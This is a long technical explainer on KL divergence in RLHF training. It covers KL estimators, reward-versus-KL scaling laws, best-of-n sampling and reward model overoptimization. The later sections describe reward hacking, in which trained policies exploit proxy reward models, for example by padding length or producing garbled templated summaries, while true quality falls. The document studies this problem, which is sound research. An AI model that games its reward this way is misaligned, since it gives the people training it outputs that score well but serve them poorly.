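Some trainers replace the reference model between rounds, which resets the logged KL to zero. In *Safe RLHF*, for example, the second round uses the policy from the first round as its reference. When the rounds are plotted end to end, the KL curve has a sawtooth shape.

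Replacing the reference also removes the accumulated penalty. At λ = 0.05 and 16 nats, the penalized reward jumps by 0.8 points even though the policy's responses haven't changed. The policy can then move away from the new reference with little penalty, so both KL and the reward model score may start climbing again after a plateau.

Adding up the peaks of the sawtooth can badly understate the total drift. If two rounds each end at 16 nats and push in the same direction, their distances (the square roots of KL) add to 4 + 4 = 8, which puts the policy 64 nats from the original model. If the directions are unrelated, the total is about 32 nats, the sum of the two peaks. Gao and colleagues add distances, as in the first case, when they analyze repeated rounds, but they present this as a simplifying assumption.

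Always measuring KL from the original SFT model, whichever model the penalty uses, avoids the problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares several ways to start each of four rounds of training. The KL curve began at zero when a round started from the SFT model, but at a large value when it started from the previous round's policy, because the drift had compounded.

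### How a trainer estimates KL from samples

An exact calculation would compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory, as *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes. Trainers usually look only at the tokens that the policy sampled. There are three common estimators, known as k1, k2 and k3 and associated with a 2020 post by John Schulman, the first author of PPO. With q = π_ref/π for a sampled token, they are:

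- k1 = −log q
- k2 = (log q)²/2
- k3 = q − 1 − log q

The first is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's. Its average over the policy's own samples is the KL by definition, but single values can be negative because the policy sometimes samples a token that the reference model gives a higher probability than the policy does.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and the policy gives them 60% and 40%. The true KL is 0.0201 nats.

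| | First token | Second token | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.1823 | −0.2231 | 0.0201 |
| k2 | 0.0166 | 0.0249 | 0.0199 |
| k3 | 0.0157 | 0.0269 | 0.0201 |

The k1 values are about ten times as large as the KL, and some are positive while others are negative, so a small batch can easily average below zero. This is why a logged KL may dip below zero early in training, when the true value is still tiny. k2 is never negative but is slightly off on average. k3 is also never negative, and its average is correct because the term it adds to k1, q − 1, averages to zero under the policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) used k3 in its PPO runs, citing Schulman for the estimator's low variance.

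That advantage holds only while the two models are close. If the policy samples a token that it gives a probability of 1% and the reference model gives 50%, k1 is −3.9 and k3 is 45, so one such token can cause a spike in a k3 curve.

A KL estimator can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. The recipe described earlier subtracts k1 from the reward, but some trainers add an estimator to the loss and differentiate it. If that estimator is k1, its gradient on fresh samples averages to zero, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. The penalty would have no average effect, so KL would grow as though λ were zero, although the logged values would still be correct. With k3, the average gradient is the gradient of the reverse KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which behaves similarly near the reference model but differently further away.

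*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) summarizes two 2025 papers on these choices. Shah and colleagues found that several common KL estimators can produce biased gradients and affect stability. Liu and colleagues worked out when common implementations are sound, and identified a further bias when a trainer reuses samples from an older policy without reweighting them.

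Tang and colleagues analyze clipping, in which the trainer caps each response's log ratio at a threshold. A lower threshold reduces noise but introduces an error that more samples don't remove. If a trainer clips at 20 nats and logs the clipped values, the curve can't rise above 20 however far the policy drifts. Once a response passes the threshold, drifting further also doesn't increase its penalty.

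### Reported magnitudes

Published KL values vary widely. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used PPO with an adaptive KL coefficient and discarded every run whose final KL exceeded 20, because higher values tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

| Work | Policy size | λ | Reported KL | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 13 million to 52 billion | 0.001 | typically below 100 | nats per response |
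| Wolf and colleagues | 410 million | 0.0001 | up to 200 and beyond, within 6,000 steps | nats per response |
| Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive text | 774 million | adaptive | target of 6 | nats per 24-token response |
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive text | 774 million | adaptive | target of 10 | nats per 24-token response |
| *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* | – | adaptive, starting at 0.2 to 0.4 | at most 20 in the runs it kept | nats per response |

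Total KL depends on response length, so dividing by length changes how runs compare. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats over 24 tokens is 0.42 nats per token. At the same rate, a 240-token response would have a KL of 100 nats. The total can also rise within a run because responses get longer. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT runs, responses grew from 100 to 230 tokens. At a constant 0.2 nats per token, that growth alone would raise the total from 20 to 46 nats.

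A per-token figure still wouldn't give a KL that is safe for every run. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and keep KL low. The limit also depends on the reward model. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats, but policies trained in later rounds against retrained reward models still had positive gold scores at high KL. A threshold from another project is useful only if the task, response length, reward model and training method are similar, and even then it needs checking against true quality.

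### Bends and spikes that suggest a bug

The first logged KL, measured before any update, should be zero apart from rounding error. A clearly positive value suggests that the trainer loaded the wrong reference checkpoint, left dropout on or runs the two models at different numerical precision. A positive value is expected, however, if the run deliberately starts from a later policy but measures KL from the SFT model.

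If KL stays at exactly zero while the score changes, the trainer may be comparing the policy with itself, for example because the policy and reference share weights. A sudden fall to zero mid-run usually means the trainer has replaced the reference model, either by design or by mistake when resuming from a checkpoint.

With k1, a few negative values near the start are noise, but a persistently negative average means that the samples don't come from the distribution the trainer is scoring. In the two-token example, drawing the tokens equally often instead of 60% and 40% of the time would give an average of −0.020. One possible cause is using different temperatures for sampling and scoring. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this mismatch by building the temperature into the starting model, so that sampling and scoring used the same distribution.

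A KL spike that lasts only one batch often comes from a few unusual responses, which you can find by looking at the KL of each response. A jump that persists means the policy itself has moved, so the next thing to check is the KL between successive policies at that step. Lambert says a very large KL usually indicates a bug or a broken model, but it helps to check first whether the log sums or averages KL over tokens and whether the responses have suddenly become longer.

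## What each further gain in reward costs in KL

Two PPO runs with different learning rates can pass through much the same policies at different speeds, so their curves can look very different when plotted against training steps. Plotting the reward model score against KL from the reference model removes the difference in speed. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe such curves as the customary way to compare alignment methods. The aim is to get the most reward for the least drift, since a policy that stays close to the reference model should keep most of that model's other abilities.

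The plot can show either the checkpoints of a single run or only the final policies of many runs with different penalty coefficients, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* does. Many authors put √KL on the horizontal axis because the curve is then often close to a straight line, which makes any bend easy to see.

### A straight line across model sizes

Anthropic trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL for much of training. The plots of reward against √KL were roughly parallel across sizes, so the policies differed more in their starting reward than in how much reward they gained for a given increase in √KL.

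According to the paper, reward grows with √KL near the starting model because KL grows with the square of a change to the policy, while reward grows in proportion to the change. Reward grows proportionally because nobody has yet optimized the starting model for this reward, so some small change will raise it. The argument wouldn't work for a model already at a peak of the reward, where small changes in any direction gain nothing.

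If the lines are parallel, a training run on a small policy can be used to predict the reward of a larger one. For example, if a small policy starts at a score of 0.5 and reaches 2.5 at 25 nats, it has gained 2 points over a √KL of 5, a slope of 0.4. A large policy that starts at 1.5 should then reach about 3.5 at 25 nats. Anthropic suggests this use, but only as a conjecture.

### The law in a case that can be solved exactly

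The argument from small changes covers only the start of a run. For normally distributed scores, the square-root law holds at any distance.

Suppose the reference model's scores on a prompt are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best policy under a penalty coefficient λ weights each response by exp(r/λ), as described earlier, so its scores have a density proportional to

exp(−(r − μ)²/(2σ²)) · exp(r/λ)

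Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + σ²/λ, so the gain in reward is σ²/λ.

The policy changes a response's probability only according to its score, so the KL between the policies equals the KL between the two score distributions. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, that is the squared difference of the means divided by 2σ², which gives the figure quoted in the previous section:

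KL = (σ²/λ)² / (2σ²) = σ²/(2λ²)

Eliminating λ gives the law:

gain = σ·√(2·KL)

The table shows four values of λ with σ = 1.

| λ | Gain in score | KL (nats) | Average gain per nat | Marginal gain per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Each halving of λ doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL. At the resting point, the marginal gain per nat must equal λ. This is half the average gain per nat, so the penalty λ·KL equals half the total gain. At λ = 0.25, for example, the policy gains 4 points of reward and incurs a penalty of 2.

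Here σ is the standard deviation of reward among responses to the same prompt. Differences in reward between easy and hard prompts don't help the policy increase reward, since it doesn't affect which prompts it gets. If σ varies between prompts, the law still holds on average, with the root mean square of the individual values replacing σ.

When scores are normally distributed, as in this example, the line stays straight however far the policy moves, so a straight line alone doesn't show that the policy has changed little. This weakens the conclusion in Anthropic's paper that the straight line is a sign most of training stays in the region of small changes.

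### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling raises the reward without any training. The reference model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The result behaves like a new policy, whose KL from the reference has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from giving each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. A single random response is equally likely to have any rank, so the density of its rank is 1. The rank of the best of n responses has density n·u^(n−1), because any of the n can be the best and the other n − 1 must rank below it. The log ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The average of log u over best-of-n responses is −1/n, so the KL, which is the average log ratio, is log n − (n − 1)/n.

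The KL is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. The next table assumes normally distributed scores and compares the average gain from best-of-n with that of the best penalized policy at the same KL, both in units of σ.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain of the best penalized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
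| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n gets more than 90% of the possible gain in every row. Its gain is also nearly proportional to the square root of the KL. Between n = 16 and n = 1,000, the KL rises by a factor of 3.2 and the gain by a factor of 1.8.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which papers had long treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n is, sampling can at most return the good output every time, which gives a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing with n. It is accurate when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below one, so that the n samples are almost certainly all different. This condition usually holds for long free-form answers but often fails for one-word answers.

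Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to increase reward. Best-of-n needed only about 10 nats even with 60,000 samples. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting model, whereas each PPO step builds on the policy from the previous step. Best-of-n also keeps the reference model's proportions among responses with the same score, so it can't change anything the score ignores. PPO, as noted earlier, also shifts wording that earns no reward.

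Best-of-n can't replace PPO at larger distances, though, because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with KL. Reaching 30 nats would take about 29 trillion responses per prompt.

### A ceiling on the reward at each KL

Anthropic's paper also guessed that the straight line might be an upper limit on the reward at a given KL. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a version of this. The proof assumes that the scores of the reference model's responses are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution. Formally, for every number t,

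log E_ref[exp(t·(r − r̄))] ≤ t²σ²/2

where r̄ is the reference model's mean score and σ is a constant. For normally distributed scores, σ is the standard deviation. Otherwise it may have to be larger.

The proof uses a standard result, the Donsker-Varadhan representation of KL. It implies that for any policy with a finite KL and any positive t,

t·gain ≤ KL + log E_ref[exp(t·(r − r̄))]

The assumption limits the last term to t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

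gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

Since this holds for every positive t, the tightest limit comes from the t that makes the right side smallest, √(2·KL)/σ. The result is

gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL)

With σ = 1 and 8 nats, t is 4 and the limit is 8/4 + 4/2 = 4 points. The best penalized policy in the normal example gained exactly 4 points at 8 nats, so the limit can't be lowered without further assumptions.

The proof doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, so the ceiling applies to PPO, best-of-n and any future algorithm. A better algorithm can only bring a policy closer to the ceiling. Mroueh points out that the ceiling depends on the tails of the reference model's scores, so one way to raise it is to start from a model that writes exceptionally good responses more often.

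If high scores are more common than the assumption allows, the ceiling is higher. For sub-gamma distributions, a broader class, it is σ·√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c measures how heavy the tail is. With σ = 1 and c = 0.1, the first term is 4 points at 8 nats and the second adds only 0.8. At 200 nats, both terms are 20 points.

The ceiling that applies to a real reward model is hard to determine. At 30 nats, the best policy in the normal example has an average score 7.7 standard deviations above the reference model's. The reference model would produce a response scoring that high less than once in 100 trillion attempts, so no practical sample is large enough to check whether its scores are still close to normal there. The ceiling also applies only to the reward model score, so reaching it doesn't guarantee any improvement in true quality.

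### Reading the slope from a log

The reward gained per nat of KL can fall during a run for two reasons, and only the second suggests a problem. The policy may be moving along the √KL line, where each nat adds less reward than the one before. Or it may be falling below the line, which means its recent changes are adding less reward than the earlier trend predicts.

To tell these apart, calculate the slope between two checkpoints:

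a = (r₂ − r₁) / (√KL₂ − √KL₁)

Here r is the reward model score without the KL penalty, and KL is the total per response. While the policy stays on the line, a is constant and the marginal gain per nat is a/(2·√KL). The table applies this formula to an invented training log.

| KL (nats) | √KL | Score | Slope a since previous row | Gain per nat since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | – | – |
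| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 36 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 8 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

Between 4 and 36 nats, the gain per nat falls from 0.250 to 0.050, but the slope of reward against the square root of KL stays at 0.5, so the run is still converting movement away from the reference policy into reward equally well. After 36 nats, the slope falls to 0.1. The policy scores 3.7 at 64 nats, whereas it would have scored 4.5 if the slope had stayed at 0.5.

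The slope also gives an estimate of where a fixed penalty should stop the run. Another nat is worth its penalty as long as a/(2·√KL) is greater than λ, so KL should level off near

KL = (a/(2λ))²

With a = 0.5, the estimate is 25 nats at λ = 0.05 and 156 nats at λ = 0.02. It assumes that the slope stays constant, which it doesn't in the example. At λ = 0.02, moving from 36 to 64 nats adds 0.2 points of score but 0.56 points of penalty, so the penalized reward falls long before 156 nats.

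If σ is known, the ceiling gives a rough measure of efficiency. One can estimate σ by sampling several responses per prompt from the reference model, computing the variance of their scores for each prompt, averaging these variances and taking the square root. If σ is 1 in the example, the gain of 3 points at 36 nats is 35% of the ceiling of 8.5. A policy on the ceiling would achieve the same gain at 4.5 nats. Dividing by σ also makes slopes comparable between reward models with different score scales, although the comparison still depends on the shape of the tails.

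Some practical details can distort the slope:

- Checkpoints that are too close together give noisy slopes. If each mean score has a standard error of 0.05, the slope between points 0.5 apart in √KL has an error of about 0.14, compared with 0.035 for points 2 apart.
- Very early checkpoints may have a negative estimated KL, which has no square root.
- KL averaged over tokens bends the line if responses get longer during the run. Multiplying each checkpoint's value by its mean response length approximately restores the total.

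The slope can also fall because little reward is left to gain. In the example with one good and one bad output, a policy that always gives the good output reaches the highest possible reward at 0.69 nats. A reward model that gives nearly equal scores to all good responses has a similar effect. When the KL penalty undoes wasted movement, the run moves left on the plot, back towards the line. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL, runs with a penalty reached a higher reward model score than runs without one, which fits this explanation, but showed no measurable improvement in the gold score.

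### Where the relation is weak

The straight line is an approximation, and not every run shows it. Zheng and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, write that for smaller models the link between √KL and the score "appeared to be weak". Anthropic saw the pattern in policies as small as 13 million parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation. However, Anthropic's smaller policies were less stable, and it had to cut some runs short. It thinks this is probably because the reward models were trained on responses from 52-billion-parameter models, which made the small policies' text unfamiliar to them. The lines were also cleaner with the 52-billion-parameter reward model than with reward models matched to the policy's size. Zheng and colleagues also report that their over-optimized policy produced responses unlike those in their reward model's training data. The quality of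 the reward model may therefore matter more than the size of the policy.

Gao and colleagues also saw roughly straight lines, but with a bend at low KL and a few outliers among very small reward models and datasets. They could not find a formula that fitted the reward model score well. For best-of-n, a straight line looked right but fitted poorly, and for both best-of-n and RL, the curves they fitted predicted scores that were too low at higher KL. A line through the first few checkpoints is therefore a poor forecast of the score much later in a run. Measuring the slope between later checkpoints, rather than from the start, keeps an early bend from affecting it.

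Comparing the end points of different runs is even riskier. In the plot from *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, training noise makes the reward curves for PPO and the paper's own algorithm dip in places as KL increases, even after smoothing. A slope calculated from two such runs could be negative even though reward normally rises with KL. Repeating each setting with several random seeds makes the comparison safer.

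KL also doesn't measure how hard an algorithm has optimized the reward. At 6 nats, best-of-n has picked the best of about 1,000 responses, while a PPO policy may only have begun to improve. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. In their experiments, the two methods looked much more alike when matched by reward model score, although some differences remained. A KL budget that works for best-of-n is likely to stop PPO far too early.

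## Why true quality can peak while the reward keeps rising

A reward model score is a prediction of what people would prefer, and PPO changes the text being scored. With enough training against a frozen reward model, true quality can stop improving and then fall while the score keeps rising. The reward and KL curves don't show this turning point because the trainer computes both without new human judgments.

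### What human raters saw

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tested this with human labelers. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO against one reward model with a range of KL penalty coefficients. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

Light optimization improved the summaries, according to labelers. With stronger optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted. Eventually, policies with higher reward model scores wrote summaries that labelers liked less.

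Samples from a policy at a KL of 250 nats show what kind of text the reward model scored highly. One post was by a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of other posts followed nearly the same template, including the misspellings, though they still conveyed the rough gist. If these summaries are about 50 tokens long, the KL averages 5 nats per token, which means a typical token is about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

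Each policy in this comparison came from a separate run with its own penalty coefficient, so the experiment shows quality peaking as KL grows across runs, rather than during a single run. It also used an earlier reward model than the paper's main results did.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how well their reward models predicted labelers' choices between two summaries from the same policy. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers 69.7% of the time on summaries from the SFT model and 62.3% of the time on summaries from the PPO policy. But labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, though the second figure has a standard error of about 6 points. Much of the drop may have occurred because the PPO policy's summaries were harder to tell apart, so lower agreement alone doesn't prove that the reward model had become worse.

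### Replacing the raters with a larger reward model

Tracing the whole curve takes far more human judgments than most projects can afford. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by letting a large reward model play the part of the human raters. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as this "gold" model, and proceeded as follows:

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model scored them. The higher-scoring response in each pair always counted as the preferred one.
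2. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which 10% were kept aside for validation.
3. The other 90,000 comparisons served to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. PPO trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with no KL penalty in the main runs, and the gold model scored the resulting policies.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" shifts the scores so that the starting policy averages zero under every reward model, and rescales the gold scores to a variance of one. In its main experiments, the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy reward kept rising.

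An example from best-of-n sampling with a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model shows how this can happen. The prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, the one the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

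The same riddle shows that the gold score isn't true quality either. Among 30,000 responses, the proxy scored a description of a pothole highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, above the sponge. Gao and colleagues note that their setup omits any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. If the proxy and gold model share an error, exploiting that error raises both scores, so the experiment may understate overoptimization.

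### The law and its peak

For PPO, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the formula

R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d), where d = √KL

Here R is the gain over the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain equals α at a distance of 1, and β sets how quickly the average gain per unit of distance shrinks as the policy moves further away.

To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

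dR/dd = α − β·ln d − β = 0

This gives the distance d\* at which the gold score is highest:

d\* = exp(α/β − 1)

At that distance, α − β·ln d\* equals β, so the gain at the peak is

R\* = β·d\*

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold score peaks at a gain of about 3.1, when the distance is 10.3 and the KL divergence is about 106 nats.

Measuring distance in units of d\* removes both constants. If x is the policy's distance divided by d\*, substituting x·d\* into the law gives

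R(x·d\*)/R\* = x·(1 − ln x)

The table applies this to the example.

| Distance relative to the peak (x) | KL in the example (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 68 | 98% |
| 1 | 106 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 153 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 239 | 89% |
| 2 | 425 | 61% |
| 2.72 (e) | 786 | 0% |

The gold score curve is very flat near its peak. A policy anywhere between 68 and 153 nats of KL keeps about 98% of the best possible gain. This makes the exact peak hard to locate, because evaluation noise can easily hide a 2% difference. But when √KL reaches twice its value at the peak, 39% of the gain in gold score is gone, while the proxy reward would be about twice as high as at the peak, since it grows roughly in proportion to √KL.

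Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so x can stand for training time. If the gold score peaks at step 1,000, stopping anywhere from step 800 to step 1,200 keeps 98% of the gain. Stopping at step 2,000 keeps 61%, and by around step 2,700 the gold score is back where it started. These step counts don't apply if a penalty holds KL down or the learning rate decays.

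These shares follow from the fitted law, and nobody has measured them separately. The law fails near the starting model, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which gives a finite slope but predicted later scores much less accurately. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d. This required an extra constant, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was nearly logarithmic.

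Forecasting the peak from early checkpoints is riskier still, because d\* depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, the peak moves as follows:

| β | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 403 | 5.0 |
| 0.30 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 0.35 | 41 | 2.2 |

An error of 0.05 in β changes the predicted KL by a factor of roughly three or four.

For best-of-n sampling, the law is R(d) = d·(α − β·d), with different constants. Gao and colleagues tested this formula more strictly than the PPO one. They chose it after looking only at samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For PPO, they checked that fits to low-KL data extended to higher KL, but they had already used the full curves to choose the formula.

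Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated PPO and best-of-n summaries similarly when their average reward model scores were the same. In the simulated study, PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allow more optimization before quality falls. With the data and policy size fixed, Gao and colleagues found that one value of α fitted PPO runs against all their proxy reward models, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the law, a lower β with the same α means a later and higher peak. Gao and colleagues excluded their smallest proxies from the fits because these had fewer than 3 million parameters and barely beat chance at predicting the gold model's preferences.

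More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although the constants followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't raise the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it a great deal. The reward models were therefore limited by the amount of preference data rather than the number of training steps.

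A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons may not be enough to predict how much optimization it can withstand. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this in best-of-n experiments.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between the proxy and gold scores. The larger policy therefore didn't seem to exploit the reward model faster, though this may not hold for other policy sizes because the comparison covers only two.

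### The KL penalty acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty can stop the policy before it moves too far, but doesn't steer it towards better responses at the same KL. When they varied the penalty coefficient, the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as ending the run sooner would have.

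At a given KL, however, penalized runs reached a higher proxy score than unpenalized runs, so the gap between the proxy and gold scores was wider. A practitioner looking only at the training log would think the penalty had produced a better policy. Gao and colleagues say they don't know why PPO's own limits on each update, which also slow the growth of KL, seem to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

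They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. In a public exchange about the paper, a reader pointed out that two policies with equal gold scores but different proxy scores can't be the same policy, so the penalty isn't equivalent to early stopping in every respect. A member of the team guessed that penalized runs need many more steps to reach the same KL, and that the policy may use the extra steps to exploit the proxy. If so, the difference might disappear with a good enough reward model. The team had also seen the effect in other environments, but some evidence suggested that it didn't occur with other hyperparameters.

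Lambert instead writes that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though training may take more steps to reach that KL. He gives no measurements, and the simulated study found a wider gap and an unchanged gold score. Since that study covers one environment and comes with a caution about its settings, the effect is worth testing in each new setup by training with and without the penalty and comparing true quality at matched KL.

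### Why noise alone doesn't produce a peak

Even a reward model with no systematic bias makes random errors, so selecting responses by score favors those whose scores happen to be too high, just as the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

Gao and colleagues analyze a simple model in which the proxy reward equals the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the average gold score of responses with a proxy reward of s is

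E[gold | proxy = s] = s · V_gold / (V_gold + V_noise)

where V_gold and V_noise are the two variances. With variances of 1 and 0.5, each extra point of proxy reward comes with two thirds of a point of gold score. The remaining third is selected noise.

We can combine this with the square-root law from the previous section. The proxy reward's standard deviation is √1.5, or 1.22, so the best penalized policy at 8 nats gains 4.9 points of proxy reward and 3.3 points of gold score. At 32 nats, both gains double, to 9.8 and 6.5. The gap between them widens from 1.6 to 3.3 points, but the gold score never falls, so a growing gap is compatible with steady improvement.

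Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for noise confined to a narrow range. Because their gold scores eventually fell, they conclude that either the noise violates these assumptions or something besides noise contributes to the decline.

A misleading correlation can have much the same effect as noise. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy can then raise its score by adding words without adding information. Quality stays the same in this case, so the gap between score and quality widens, but this doesn't explain why quality would fall.

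### When errors can be enormous

The result depends partly on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed ones, whose probability falls more slowly.

With heavy tails, a policy can raise its average reward by as much as it likes with almost no KL. Suppose that one response in a billion from the reference model has an error above 1,000 points, and that the chance of an error larger than t falls as 1/t³. A new policy produces such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average reward rises by at least about 10 points, while its KL is only

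0.01·ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99·ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats

For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling in the previous section means that the same gain requires at least 50 nats. The heavy-tailed policy can achieve it with even less KL by moving further into the tail. If it raises the share of responses with errors above a million points to one in 100,000, it still gains at least 10 points, at a KL of about 0.0003 nats. In each case, nearly all its responses are no better or worse than before. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that such policies exist with KL arbitrarily close to zero, so a KL penalty can't rule them out.

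PPO wouldn't necessarily find one, since it learns from sampled responses and would almost never sample one that is one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues likewise say that the outcome depends on how training unfolds, and that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. The 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed, as were a smaller reward model's scores for random token sequences. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to classify but consistent with light tails. Because sampling can easily miss extreme cases, they also searched automatically for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340.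 Using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points.

The search couldn't cover every sequence, but it showed no sign of the heavy-tailed failure. That makes the peak harder to explain, because Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality grows without bound as the penalty coefficient shrinks to zero. They think the gold scores in the simulated study fell because the errors weren't independent of quality, although they don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

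### Errors that depend on the response

One of their examples shows how this dependence can create a peak. True quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ordinary responses, with quality between −1 and 1, the reward model adds a random error with mean 0 and variance 4. It scores all other responses without error. The reward model is therefore unbiased at every level of quality.

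Now keep only responses with a score above some threshold and calculate their average true quality. Numerical integration gives these values:

| Minimum score | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

A mild threshold removes many bad responses, but a strict one keeps mostly ordinary responses with large positive errors, because these outnumber the excellent responses that deserve the same score. Average quality therefore peaks and then falls, even though every error is light-tailed. At thresholds above about 4, the average slowly rises again towards 1, the upper end of the ordinary range, because the largest errors favor the best ordinary responses. Kwa and colleagues instead give the limit as 0. Quality is bounded in both cases.

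In PPO, the most likely source of such dependence is the policy's movement away from the reward model's training data, where the reward model must extrapolate. Suppose the training responses run from 50 to 200 tokens and the longer ones are usually better. The reward model may learn that extra tokens always raise the score. PPO can then push responses to 600 tokens, which is far too long for readers, while the score keeps rising. Unlike selection on noise, this can make the responses worse than they were before.

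Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main reason their gold scores fell. They think it accounts for most of the β term, while noise appears as the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and α. A lower β for larger reward models would then mean that these models extrapolate more reliably. They inferred this division from the shape of the curves and didn't measure either cause separately. In a broader survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues give the same explanation, that strong optimization moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

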